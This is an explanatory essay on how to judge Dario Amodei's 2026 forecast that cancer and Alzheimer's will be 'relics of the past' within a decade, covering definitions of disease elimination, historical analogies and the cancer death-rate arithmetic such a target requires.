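# How to judge Dario Amodei's forecast that cancer and Alzheimer's will be gone by about 2036

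## What Amodei said, and what a resolution criterion has to settle

On 10 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in "less than a decade". Cancer is a family of diseases in which cells multiply out of control, and Alzheimer's is a progressive brain disease that is the most common cause of dementia. Governments and researchers already count how many people develop and die of these diseases, so in principle anyone could check in 2036 whether the forecast came true.

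The forecast is hard to check because Amodei gave no measure, place or data source. Suppose that by 2036 cancer deaths have halved in rich countries, doctors diagnose as many cancers as ever, and a new drug prevents Alzheimer's in people who start it at fifty. People could disagree about whether he was right. Forecasters try to avoid such disputes by agreeing beforehand on a resolution criterion, a rule about which observable facts make a forecast count as right or wrong. A criterion for this forecast has to start from his exact words.

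### The roadshow statement

Amodei was speaking to investors before Anthropic, his company and the maker of the Claude AI models, sold shares to the public for the first time. On 10 November, Anthropic opened its roadshow, the series of presentations a company gives to potential buyers before such a sale (Anthropic, 2026). The roadshow included a video about 42 minutes long, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). In it, Amodei mentioned "things like" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness, then said "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", as transcribed in *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026).

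That sentence, the roadshow statement, uses an unqualified "will be". The hedge, "I think", sits inside the phrase about time, so on a close reading Amodei was sure of the outcome and a little less sure of the date, though few people place hedges that carefully when speaking on camera. He gave no probability, so a judge can mark the forecast right or wrong but cannot assess whether his confidence was well calibrated. He also didn't say in that sentence that AI would be the cause. The setting leaves little doubt that he meant it, but taken literally, the statement would come true even if the cures were developed without AI.

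The sentence names four diseases, so the whole claim is true only if it holds for all four. Failure on either cancer or Alzheimer's would make it false, but confirming it would also require checking heart disease and mental illness.

Elsewhere in the video Amodei did state a condition, saying that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", in which humanity solves problems that have eluded it for millennia. That condition probably does not cover the four diseases. *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026), a blog post from the same day, transcribes a clip in which Amodei goes straight from "less than a decade" to a different remark, that the company that gets the risks right will also be the one society trusts to operate. Unless somebody cut the clip at that point, the disease forecast is unconditional.

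Within two days, other people had replaced his phrase with different claims. A post on X with 2.45 million views, reproduced in Marcus's *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (2026), said the diseases "will be cured in less than 10 years". TechSpot used "eliminate" in its headline. Ramesh's *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (2026) softened the claim to "could help cure", and EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) softened it further. These are different predictions. A curable disease can stay common, and many countries have eliminated polio, which has no cure, by preventing it. Some of the backlash is therefore at least as much about the rewording as about the original. Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, said publicly that *curing* cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was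 impossible, as Constantin reported, and the doctors TechSpot cited objected that long trials rule out a complete *cure* by then.

### What Amodei had written before

Amodei had made a longer and more careful version of the forecast two years earlier, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described what the world might look like if advanced AI went well, and discussed diseases one at a time.

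Amodei expected the "elimination of most cancer" and wrote that "reductions of 95% or more in both mortality and incidence seem possible". He thought cancer was probably the hardest disease on his list to eliminate completely, and said he would not be surprised if some rare, difficult cancers persisted. He gave no number for Alzheimer's. He saw a good chance that "relatively simple interventions" would eventually prevent it once scientists understood its cause, but warned that existing damage "may be very difficult to reverse". He mentioned heart disease only in a catch-all entry on improved treatment, where he noted that deaths from it had already fallen by more than half. He guessed that most mental illness "can probably be cured".

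Before listing the physical diseases, Amodei warned that he had used no rigorous method and that the details would almost certainly prove wrong. He wanted to convey how radical a change readers should expect. His warning is a reason not to treat the 95% as a promise.

Amodei returned to the subject on X on 15 August 2026. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) quotes him as admitting that AI firms "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" and saying that the best answer to critics would be "actually curing cancer" and other diseases. According to the Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO称AI信任要靠“治愈癌症” 马斯克点评* (2026), he also conceded that the line about AI curing cancer had become more of a cliché than an inspiration. The News International's *Anthropic’s CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026) reported on 28 August that he had said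 in a "recent post", apparently the same one, that AI could help cure most human diseases in the next five to ten years. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reported the same range on 23 September, possibly from a later statement. "Most diseases" is a weak claim for present purposes, since medicine could cure most diseases and still fail on both cancer and Alzheimer's.

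The last text before the video is a letter from Anthropic's seven co-founders that accompanied the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quoted the passage on disease. The founders expected AI to speed up biology and medicine profoundly, "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia", and listed cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease among them. They left out mental illness and gave no date. In the extract on Anthropic's offering site, cures for major diseases come "within reach" only if people manage AI well. The wording "will be relics of the past" came two weeks later.

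| Text | Date | Claim about cancer and Alzheimer's | Condition | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 essay | October 2024 | End of most cancer, with cuts of 95% or more "possible"; prevention of Alzheimer's | Arrival of "powerful AI" | 5–10 years after that arrival |
| Post on X | August 2026 | AI could help cure most human diseases | None in the press reports | 5–10 years |
| Founders' letter | October 2026 | AI "potentially curing" both | Good management of AI | None |
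| Roadshow statement | 10 November 2026 | Both "relics of the past" | None in the sentence | Less than 10 years |

### When the forecast falls due

Counted from the video's release, "less than a decade" means before 10 November 2036. Health statistics usually cover calendar years, and the last full year before that deadline is 2035. A strict judge would therefore use the 2035 figures, although a lenient one would accept those for 2036.

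The post on X gives nearly the same answer. Five to ten years from 15 August 2026 run from August 2031 to August 2036.

The deadline in Amodei's 2024 essay depends on when powerful AI exists, because his "5-10 year clock" starts then. He defined powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing experiments and controlling laboratory equipment, and could work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He predicted that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress in five to ten years with such a system.

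Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might also take much longer. For an aggressive AI timeline, his essay gave a range of seven to twelve years, which is two years until powerful AI arrives plus five to ten years of work after that. Counted from October 2024, the range runs from October 2031 to October 2036.

So the latest date in the essay's aggressive case and the roadshow deadline fall within about a month of each other, but only if powerful AI existed by about November 2026. Each year of delay moves the essay's window back a year. If powerful AI arrives at the start of 2029, the ten years end at the start of 2039, more than two years after the roadshow deadline. A judge who keeps the condition that powerful AI must come first would also need a second resolution criterion for its arrival, and people could argue over that one just as long.

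### Whether to read the statement through the essay

The roadshow statement lacks both the condition and the numbers of the 2024 essay. Should a judge put them back?

There is a decent case for using the essay to interpret the statement in the video. Amodei wrote the essay and made the statement, both cover the same subject, and their dates nearly coincide. The essay explains what he expected for each disease, in more detail than one spoken sentence allows. The wording is also similar. In the essay he wrote of scourges that had "haunted humanity for millennia", and in the video he spoke of problems that had eluded humanity for as long. EconoTimes took this approach, telling its readers that the timeline depended on when powerful AI arrived and that the aims differed from disease to disease.

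But Amodei could have repeated his qualifications and did not. Investors watching the video heard "will be", while the essay's wording was "seem possible". The two texts also describe different outcomes in places. Better treatment of heart disease, which is the essay's aim, would not make it a relic of the past. Preventing Alzheimer's without reversing the damage in existing patients would leave a great many people with the disease in 2036. The essay's closest counterpart to "relics of the past" also has a later and less definite date. Amodei wrote that he *hoped* disease would sound to today's children, once they had grown up, "the way scurvy, smallpox, or bubonic plague sounds to us", and many of those children will still be at school in 2036.

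How to judge the forecast depends largely on why the condition is missing from the video. Amodei may have believed by November 2026 that powerful AI had arrived or was about to. In that case he had no reason to mention the condition, and the essay's reasoning gives ten years from the video. Or he may have shortened a familiar argument for the camera and still had the condition in mind. His words in the video don't show which explanation is right.

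A sensible test would take its outcomes from the essay and its date from the video. The outcomes are Amodei's own, and a judge can measure them, at least for cancer. The test should leave out the essay's condition, which starts the period only when powerful AI arrives. With that condition, if cancer were still common in late 2036, a defender could reply that powerful AI had come later than expected and the period had not ended, so no result in that year could count against the forecast. Amodei attached no condition to the period he named in the roadshow statement, so it is fair to judge him by it.

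### Four ways to count a disease

The essay's target for cancer includes both "mortality" and "incidence", and its aim for Alzheimer's is prevention. These terms refer to different statistics.

In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 400 develop a certain disease in one year. Its incidence, the number of new cases in a population in a year, is therefore 400 per 100,000. Its prevalence is the number of residents living with the disease on a given day, which is 3,000 in this town. During the year 280 residents die of it, so its mortality rate is 280 per 100,000.

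The three numbers can move in different directions. A drug that keeps patients alive without curing them lowers mortality and raises prevalence, while incidence doesn't change. A perfect preventive takes incidence to zero at once, but prevalence falls slowly. If 280 of the town's 3,000 patients die of the disease and no others leave the count, 2,720 people still have it a year later. This makes the 2024 essay's forecast for Alzheimer's difficult to judge, because prevention could bring incidence to zero while prevalence remained high.

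Death rates also depend on the age of the population, since both cancer and Alzheimer's mainly affect old people. Suppose 80,000 of the town's residents are under 65 and die of the disease at a rate of 100 per 100,000, while the other 20,000 die of it at a rate of 1,000 per 100,000. There are then 80 + 200 = 280 deaths. Ten years later, better treatment has cut the risk by a tenth in both groups, to 90 and 900 per 100,000, but the town has aged, and 30,000 of its 100,000 residents are now 65 or older. There are now 63 + 270 = 333 deaths. The crude rate, meaning deaths divided by population, has risen by 19%, even though the risk at any given age has fallen.

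An age-standardised rate removes this distortion by applying the new risks to a fixed age structure. Using the town's original structure gives 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 900 = 252 per 100,000, which correctly shows a 10% fall from 280. The choice between crude and standardised rates can determine whether a modest improvement appears as a fall or a rise, but it matters much less for a huge improvement. If the risk at every age had fallen by 95%, the crude rate in the older town would still have dropped by 93%.

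### The blanks in the forecast

A resolution criterion for the roadshow statement has to supply seven things that Amodei left out or left loose.

- The outcome. Deaths, new cases and people living with the disease are all candidates, and so is the existence of a cure that few patients have yet received.
- The threshold. For cancer the essay offers 95%. For Alzheimer's it offers nothing, and "relics of the past" is not a number.
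- The baseline. A 95% cut from the rates of 2024 and a 95% cut from those of 2026 are almost the same target. A much earlier starting year is another matter. Amodei put the fall in cancer death rates at about 2% a year over the last few decades, and 25 years at that pace amount to a drop of roughly 40%, which the forecast would get for free.
- The place. Taken at face value, "relics of the past" means everywhere. In the essay Amodei noted that poverty and inequality would decide whether infectious diseases vanished from the whole world or only from parts of it, but he drew no such line for cancer or Alzheimer's. A judge who looks only at the United States is testing an easier claim.
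- The date. It is 10 November 2036 on the plain reading, with the choice between the figures for 2035 and 2036 still to make.
- The data source. Death certificates, registries of diagnosed patients and surveys that examine a sample of the population can give different totals for the same disease, so the criterion should name one before anyone knows which will be the most flattering.
- The judge. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer, and critics who have already called the forecast absurd have a stake in it too. The more exactly the other six entries are written, the less it matters who does the judging.

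## What it could mean for a disease to be a relic of the past

"Relic of the past" has no technical meaning in medicine. Public health officials have argued for decades over how to define their own terms for the end of a disease. The table lists seven outcomes that Amodei's phrase could describe, roughly from hardest to easiest to achieve.

| Reading | What would have to be true | A disease in that state now |
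|---|---|---|
| Eradication | No new cases anywhere, for good, with no further effort | Smallpox |
| Elimination in a region | No new cases in a named area, with continued effort | Polio in most countries |
| Elimination as a public health problem | Cases below a stated threshold | Leprosy in most countries |
| A large fall in deaths | Far fewer people die, whether or not fewer fall ill | Heart disease in rich countries, in part |
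| A cure for nearly every patient | Treatment almost always works, and patients get it | Appendicitis, where surgery is available |
| Control as a chronic condition | Patients live long lives on permanent treatment | HIV, for people who can get the drugs |
| Existence of a cure or preventive | Something works, but few people receive it | Cervical cancer in countries with little vaccination |

The meanings in the middle of this order are not strictly ranked. Prevention could greatly reduce cancer deaths without a cure, and even a cure that reached every patient would not change the number of new cases.

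### Eradication, elimination and control

*The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* (Dowdle, 1998) sets out definitions of the strictest terms, which experts agreed on at a workshop in March 1997. Eradication means that deliberate efforts have permanently reduced the worldwide incidence of an infection to zero, and no further measures are needed. Elimination of a disease means zero new cases in a defined area, with continued measures to keep it that way. Dowdle's example is tetanus in newborns, for which vaccination can never stop because the bacteria live in soil. Control means reducing a disease to "a locally acceptable level", again with continued measures.

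By these definitions, the 95% cut in cancer that Amodei's 2024 essay called "elimination" would count only as control, because one in twenty new cases would still occur.

The World Health Organization (WHO) also uses a looser term, elimination as a public health problem, which allows some cases to remain. WHO's *Generic Framework for Control, Elimination and Eradication of Neglected Tropical Diseases* (2016) defines it as meeting measurable global targets that WHO sets for each disease. A government that thinks it has met the targets submits a dossier, and a review panel accepts the claim or asks for more evidence. If cases later climb back above the threshold, WHO changes its records and the country loses the status.

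This is a useful model for judging Amodei's forecast because it replaces a vague word with a number that someone other than the forecaster checks. But someone has to choose the number, and The Carter Center, a US charity that fights neglected diseases, calls such thresholds "arbitrarily defined". For leprosy the threshold was one case per 10,000 people, so in a world of eight billion, nearly 800,000 people could have the disease without exceeding it.

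The definition can also change. New leprosy cases stopped falling in the 2010s, according to *Elimination of leprosy*, a page from ILEP, a federation of anti-leprosy organisations. The WHO's strategy for 2021–2030 therefore redefined elimination as an end to transmission and disease. A forecast of the "elimination of leprosy" could have come true under the old definition but not the new one.

Some of the people who wrote these definitions also disliked the vocabulary. Dowdle and seven other experts met in June 1998, and their *Post-Conference Small Group Report* (Cochi, de Quadros, Dowdle and colleagues, 1999) called "elimination as a public health problem" an "imaginative, but imprecise" use of the word. They noted that elimination and eradication are synonyms in many languages. They proposed that their colleagues consider giving up "elimination" and speaking of degrees of control instead,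 but the WHO kept the term.

### Why nobody can eradicate cancer or Alzheimer's

Every case of smallpox came from an earlier case, so once vaccinators had broken every chain of infection, no new cases could arise and they could stop vaccinating.

Cancer and Alzheimer's mostly don't work like this. A cancer begins when cells in a person's own body acquire genetic damage, and Alzheimer's develops over years in an ageing brain. Patients don't catch either disease from one another. If every cancer vanished overnight, new ones would start the next day. Each new generation would need protection from both diseases indefinitely, whereas people no longer need protection from a disease that has been eradicated.

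Dowdle thought the definitions of control and elimination could also apply to noninfectious diseases. A group of experts who examined the question in 1998 was more doubtful. *Report of the Workgroup on Noninfectious Diseases* (Dayrit, 1999) summarised eradication as "zero cases, zero risk, cessation of intervention" and concluded that most noninfectious diseases could never meet that standard. Vitamin deficiencies, for example, come back if people stop getting the vitamin.

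The group did allow an exception for diseases with a single cause that people can remove completely. Its example was bladder cancer caused by 2-naphthylamine, a chemical once common in dye-making. Ending the chemical's production and use would prevent these cancers, but not bladder cancers with other causes. Such exceptions cover only a small part of cancer. The group was also uneasy about using "elimination" for noninfectious diseases, but thought the word worth considering as a "communications and political tool" for rallying support. That may justify using it in a health campaign, but it doesn't help anyone judge a forecast.

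Eradication is an unfair test of Amodei's forecast, which would fail by definition however well medicine did. Zero cases in one region is at least conceivable, but that test is also stricter than anything Amodei described in detail, because his essay allowed for some rare cancers to persist.

### Scurvy, smallpox and plague

The essay's own comparisons, with scurvy, smallpox and bubonic plague, are a better guide. These three diseases are in very different states.

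Smallpox is the only human disease that has been eradicated. It had existed for at least 3,000 years when the last known natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, according to WHO's *Smallpox*. The WHO declared it eradicated in 1980. Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate in that it had all three of the main signs Dowdle listed for an eradicable disease: a tool that interrupts transmission, a practical way of detecting infection, and a germ that cannot survive without humans.

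Plague does not meet the last of them, because its bacteria live in wild rodents and their fleas. Countries reported 3,248 human cases between 2010 and 2015, or about 540 a year, and 584 of those patients died. Most cases since the 1990s have been in Africa. UNDRR, the United Nations office for disaster risk, names the Democratic Republic of Congo, Madagascar and Peru as the countries where plague is most entrenched. The United States averages five cases a year, according to *Plague Maps and Statistics* from CDC, the US public health agency.

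Plague killed more than 50 million people in fourteenth-century Europe. It is now a rare infection that antibiotics treat easily, but it still occurs. In June 2026 the New Mexico health department announced that a woman in Santa Fe County had died of it (Clark, *New Mexico Reports First Case Of Human Plague In 2026*, 2026). The next month, Mongolian officials, who class 17 of the country's 21 provinces as at risk, confirmed a case in a patient who had eaten marmot meat (Xinhua, *Suspected bubonic plague case confirmed in Mongolia*, 2026).

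Plague can also return after a long absence. According to the Institut Pasteur, India had an outbreak in 1994, nearly 30 years after people believed the disease had gone from the country. Mozambique had 128 cases around the same time, after more than 15 years without any. Such surprises are less likely with cancer and Alzheimer's, which don't break out suddenly, so one year's figures are a fairly safe guide to the next.

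Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C, and an ordinary diet prevents it. Doctors treat it with vitamin C for about a month, and most patients recover fully. Even so, French hospitals admitted 888 children with scurvy between January 2015 and November 2023, about 100 a year, and four of them died. Assad, Trad and colleagues (2024), in *Scurvy incidence trend among children hospitalised in France, 2015–2023*, found that by the end of that period the rate was about a third higher than it would have been had the pre-pandemic trend continued. Among children aged five to ten, it was about three times as high. The rate rose along with consumer prices, which suggests that some families could no longer afford fresh food.

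English hospitals recorded 171 admissions for scurvy in 2022–23, down from a peak of 215 four years earlier, according to the Big Issue. In the United States, *The Troubling Rise of Scurvy* (Reikersdorfer, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports 265 cases among 19.4 million child inpatients from 2016 to 2020. Almost two-thirds of those children had an autism diagnosis, and autism often goes with a very restricted diet. The paper's yearly rates, which rise from 8.2 to 26.7 per 100,000, are hard to reconcile with its totals, which work out at about 1.4 per 100,000.

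Of the three, scurvy is the closest match for Alzheimer's under the simple prevention that Amodei envisaged in his essay. Presumably, everyone in each generation would need the intervention, and a few people would still get the disease. The comparison fails for existing patients, because vitamin C heals scurvy quickly, while a preventive might not reverse Alzheimer's.

The comparisons also show that "relic" could be a demanding standard for cancer. Americans receive about two million new cancer diagnoses a year. A 95% cut would leave about 100,000, compared with about five cases of plague. A cut that large would be one of the greatest achievements in medical history, but most Americans would probably still know somebody who had had cancer.

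### The WHO's target for cervical cancer

Under a strategy the WHO launched in 2020, a country has eliminated cervical cancer as a public health problem when it has fewer than 4 new cases per 100,000 women a year.

Cervical cancer is a special case because a virus, human papillomavirus (HPV), causes nearly all of it. HPV spreads mainly through sex, and a vaccine against it has existed since 2006. PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, includes cervical cancer in its campaign to eliminate more than 30 communicable diseases by 2030. Although the disease has a known cause and a good vaccine, the WHO set its threshold for elimination above zero.

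The strategy also has three coverage goals for 2030, known as 90-70-90:

- 90% of girls fully vaccinated against HPV by the age of 15
- 70% of women screened with an accurate test by 35 and again by 45
- 90% of women with precancerous changes or cancer receiving treatment

A country could meet all three goals for health service coverage in 2030 and still stay above the threshold for new cases for decades. A girl vaccinated at 12 in 2026 will be 22 in 2036, younger than nearly all cervical cancer patients. Screening works faster because it finds precancerous changes in women who are already at risk.

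In 2020 the world rate was about 13 per 100,000, and international estimates put 172 of 185 countries at or above the threshold. Being below it isn't always a sign of success, because a country can have a low rate when few women carry the virus or when its registries miss cases.

Among countries using vaccination and screening to eliminate cervical cancer, Australia and Sweden are usually considered the closest. Australia began vaccinating girls nationwide in 2007. Its annual rate was a little over 6 cases per 100,000 women at the start of the 2020s, and its government plans to get below 4 by 2035. Sweden set a target of 2027. If Australia keeps to its plan, elimination will have taken 28 years from the start of vaccination, even in a rich country with an excellent vaccine and a well-run screening programme. A preventive for Alzheimer's or other cancers could work faster if it also helped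 people who were already old, but if it had to be started in youth, it would have little visible effect by 2036.

The figure of 4 per 100,000 doesn't work as a threshold for cancer in general, because many types of cancer are already rarer than that. If there were fifty types, each with a rate of 3.9, all of them would fall below the threshold, but together they would still account for 195 new cases per 100,000 people a year. A criterion for 2036 therefore needs a number for all cancers combined.

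### Whose relic?

Suppose somebody had predicted in 1945 that smallpox would be a relic of the past in less than a decade. According to CDC's *Global Smallpox Eradication*, the disease was gone from North America in 1952 and from Europe in 1953, so an American or European judge would have called the forecast correct. But smallpox wasn't gone from South America until 1971, Asia until 1975 and Africa until 1977, so a judge looking at the whole world would have called the forecast wrong by more than twenty years.

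The gap between places could be wider still for cancer and Alzheimer's. Rich countries had a selfish reason to help end smallpox everywhere, because travellers could carry it back to them. Dayrit's group noted that countries depend on each other much less in controlling noninfectious diseases, so a country tackling one might get weaker support from outside. The United States could make Alzheimer's rare at home and keep it rare, regardless of how common it was in Nigeria.

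In his essay, Amodei estimated that perhaps 50% of AI-driven health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He thought that countries now behind would not fully catch up, at least in the first few years. A verdict on his forecast could therefore depend on which countries we count. If cancer death rates started out equal everywhere, then fell by 95% in rich countries, where one person in six lives, and by half as much (47.5%) elsewhere, the world rate would fall by only about 55%. This example is a little harsh, since middle-income countries would probably do better than the poorest ones, but the world would still fall well short of a 95% target that rich countries had met.

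The choice between the United States and rich countries as a group can also matter. New treatments often reach American patients first, at very high prices, while other governments are still negotiating. If deaths had fallen by 96% in the United States by 2035 but by an average of 88% across rich countries, the forecast would meet a 95% threshold only in the United States.

The roadshow statement literally covers the whole world, but people who say such things often mean only the place where they live. A Londoner in 1960 could call smallpox a thing of the past without lying, although people in India were still dying of it. A judge should therefore give separate verdicts for the United States, for rich countries and for the world, and should call success in only one of them partial.

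### What people usually mean by "relic"

A relic is something left over from an earlier age, so a disease can be called a relic and still occur. Medical writers use similar language for scurvy even while they are counting patients. Assad and colleagues describe its long-standing reputation as "a rare and outdated condition", and Cadeau-Comte, Meléndez-Oliva and colleagues, in *Contemporary Scurvy in Vulnerable Populations in High-Income Countries* (2026), note that people have traditionally considered it "eradicated" in rich countries, though it never was in Dowdle's sense. Many readers also assume that plague has disappeared, which is the only reason the PBS News headline *The plague never went away* was news in October 2026.

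In ordinary speech, a disease can be a relic of the past if it is so rare that most people never encounter it. Eradication is more than this requires. Elimination in a region fits this meaning well, as does elimination as a public health problem if the threshold is a low rate of disease.

A large fall in deaths would make a disease a relic of the past only if far fewer people also got it. Appendicitis used to kill many of the people who developed it. Surgeons now save nearly all patients, but appendicitis is still common, and nobody calls it a relic. Curing nearly every cancer patient, even in the statistical sense that patients' death rate returned to that of similar people without the disease, would make cancer much less frightening. But cancer would not be a relic if two million Americans a year were still diagnosed with it and treated.

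A disease that is controlled as a chronic condition is even harder to call a relic of the past. People with HIV who take antiretroviral drugs can expect to live almost as long as anyone else, but about 40 million people have the virus, and around 630,000 died of related illnesses in 2024. A drug that held Alzheimer's at its mildest stage for the rest of a patient's life would be wonderful for families, but it would increase the number of people living with the disease.

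On the weakest reading, a disease is a relic of the past once a cure exists. A defender of the forecast is most likely to need this reading in 2036, to argue that the science was finished and only delivery remained. Amodei weakened that argument in his essay by writing that developing a cure is "one thing" and eradicating the disease from the world "another". Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis with antibiotics since around 1950, for example, and it still kills more than a million people a year.

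## How far cancer death rates would have to fall

The 95% cut in cancer deaths described in Amodei's 2024 essay would reduce the number in the United States from about 626,000 a year to about 31,000.

The larger figure, equal to about 1,700 deaths a day, is the American Cancer Society's projection for 2026 in *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026). The age-standardised death rate peaked in 1991 at about 215 per 100,000 people, after decades of heavy smoking. By 2023 it had fallen 34%, to about 142. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) puts the fall at 35%, according to The Cancer Letter's *U.S. cancer death rate declined 35% since 1991* (2026). The difference is probably because the AACR had one more year of data. The society estimates in *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) that 4.8 million fewer Americans have died of cancer since 1991 than if the rate had stayed at its peak, mainly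 because of less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Cutting the 2023 rate by 95% would bring it to about 7 per 100,000.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, estimated that cancer killed 9.7 million people worldwide in 2022, or about 92 per 100,000 after age-standardisation. This rate isn't directly comparable with the American rate of 142, because American statisticians standardise to the US population of 2000, while IARC uses a much younger model population, in which cancer deaths are rarer. By IARC's method, the American rate is slightly below the world's. A judge can use either method, but has to use the same one for the baseline and the final year.

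The number of cancer deaths is a poor measure of medical progress because it can rise while the death rate falls, as is happening now. The American Cancer Society projected 618,120 US deaths for 2025 and 626,140 for 2026. These are model estimates, which the society says to treat with caution, but a rise is expected as the number of older people grows. The United States had about 58 million people aged 65 or over in 2022 and will have more than 82 million by 2050, according to AACR's *Cancer in 2025* (2025). The contrast is greater worldwide, where annual cancer deaths rose by 74% between 1990 and 2023 while the age-standardised rate fell by 24%, according to the Global Burden of Disease study, a large international project that estimates deaths by cause.

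### How a death becomes a cancer death

When an American dies of natural causes, a doctor usually fills in the medical section of the death certificate. In the first part, the doctor lists the chain of events that led to the death, from the immediate cause back to whatever began it. The second part is for other conditions that contributed but were not in the chain. The National Center for Health Statistics, a federal agency, then codes the entries and applies international rules to choose one underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain. The main cancer death statistics count the deaths whose underlying cause is a cancer.

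Suppose a woman's breast cancer spreads to her lungs and she dies of pneumonia. Her doctor writes pneumonia on the first line of the death certificate, the spread to the lungs on the second and breast cancer on the third, and the death counts as a breast cancer death. If a man with a slow-growing prostate tumour dies of a heart attack, the tumour belongs in the second part of the certificate, if the doctor mentions it at all, and the death counts as one from heart disease.

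Doctors make mistakes on death certificates. So many rectal cancer deaths are recorded as colon cancer that the American Cancer Society reports the two together. It also expects 54,310 deaths in 2026 from "other and unspecified" cancers, partly because some certificates don't say where the cancer began. Such errors distort the figures for particular cancers but don't change the total, and that is a good reason to judge the forecast on all cancers combined.

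### The yearly fall that a target requires

If a death rate falls by the same fraction *d* every year, a fraction (1 − *d*) of it is left after one year and (1 − *d*)^*t* after *t* years. A total cut of *R* leaves 1 − *R*. Setting the two equal and solving for *d* gives

*d* = 1 − (1 − *R*)^(1/*t*)

For a 95% cut over ten years, the death rate would have to fall by about 26% a year (*d* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10)). This is much more than 95% divided by 10, because each year's percentage applies to a rate that has already shrunk. Falling by 9.5% a year for ten years would cut the death rate by only 63%.

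| Yearly fall | Total cut after ten years | US deaths a year, if the population stayed as in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (US average, 2014–2023) | 14% | 538,000 |
| 2.3% (US, 2016–2019) | 21% | 496,000 |
| 6.7% | 50% | 313,000 |
| 12.9% | 75% | 157,000 |
| 20.6% | 90% | 63,000 |
| 25.9% | 95% | 31,000 |

The first two rows show recent American trends. The 2.3% annual decline comes from the four unusually good years before the COVID-19 pandemic. The American Cancer Society's average for the decade to 2023 is 1.5%, and the American Hospital Association's *Report finds steady decline in cancer death rates* gives 1.7% for men and 1.3% for women between 2018 and 2022. If nothing special happens, it is reasonable to expect death rates to fall by about 14% to 21% over ten years.

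If the death rate falls by less than 26% in some years, it must fall by more in others to reach the target. For example, if it fell by 1.5% a year from 2025 to 2030 while researchers invented and tested new treatments, it would then have to fall by about 44% a year for five years to be 95% below its 2025 level in 2035.

The choice of baseline matters much more for a weaker target than for a 95% cut. A 95% cut from the 1991 peak would bring the rate to about 11 per 100,000, which is still 92% below the 2023 rate. But half the 1991 peak is about 108 per 100,000, only 24% below the 2023 rate. Boscoe (2019), writing for North America's association of cancer registries, calculated that the United States would reach that level in 2046 if the trend at the time continued. If the rate fell 1.5% a year from 2023, it would get there around 2041, and at 2.3% a year it would get there in 2035. The cancer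 death rate might therefore be half its 1991 peak by 2036 even if AI had contributed nothing.

### Does a century of progress add up to 95%?

Amodei put the fall in cancer death rates at 2% a year and inferred that the world was on course to eliminate most cancer this century even without powerful AI. He expected powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years.

At 2% a year, 50 years of progress would cut the death rate by 64%, and 100 years would cut it by 87%. Reaching the 95% cut in Amodei's essay would take 148 years. An 87% cut would be extraordinary, but it would leave more than two and a half times as many deaths as a 95% cut.

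The 2% annual decline is also a high estimate, at least for the United States, where the cancer death rate fell 34% from 1991 to 2023, an average of 1.3% a year. At that pace, it would fall about 73% in a century. Amodei expected progress to be roughly ten times faster than usual. To cut the death rate by 95% in ten years, progress would have to be about fifteen times faster than his 2% trend, or twenty times faster than the American average for 2014–2023.

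Amodei mentioned the trend to show that cancer can be beaten, and did not derive the 95% from it. He expected AI to produce new kinds of treatment, such as very selective drugs that attack a cancer early and treatments fitted to the genome of each patient's tumour. With such treatments, death rates need not follow the past trend.

A cancer's death rate can start to fall much faster within a few years, as happened with melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer. Before 2011, the US melanoma death rate among people aged 20 to 64 was falling by 1% to 3% a year. Then regulators approved the first of several drugs that either help the immune system attack the tumour or block a mutated protein that drives its growth. Between 2013 and 2017, the death rate in this age group fell by about 7% a year.

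But the past trend already includes new kinds of treatment. Immunotherapy, drugs aimed at particular mutations and much better hormone therapy all reached patients after 1991, and the overall death rate still fell by only 1.3% a year. For the reply to work, AI would have to find treatments faster, and those treatments would also have to be better than the breakthroughs of the last thirty years or work on far more types of cancer. That could happen, but Amodei's compressed century does not imply it.

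Part of the old progress also came from a decline in smoking that can't be repeated. Attobrah (2026) reported in *Annual Report to the Nation* that the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 22.6% in 2001 to 9.9% in 2024, so it can't fall by another 12.7 points. But less smoking doesn't explain all of the progress. Boscoe found that from 1991 the combined death rate from breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, none of them strongly linked to smoking, fell by 2.2% a year, faster than the 1.5% for lung cancer.

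The 95% figure also leaves little room for the rare, difficult cancers that Amodei thought might persist. In the United States, all remaining cancers together would have to kill fewer than about 31,000 people a year. Pancreatic cancer alone will kill an estimated 52,740 in 2026. If doctors cured every other cancer but made no progress on that one, deaths would fall by about 92% and the forecast would be wrong. Brain and oesophageal cancers are both fairly uncommon, but together they kill 34,640 people a year, so those two could also keep deaths above the limit.

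### The Cancer Moonshot goal

The US government has a target of cutting the age-standardised cancer death rate by at least 50% over 25 years. President Joe Biden set it in February 2022, when he relaunched the Cancer Moonshot, a research programme he had first led as vice-president.

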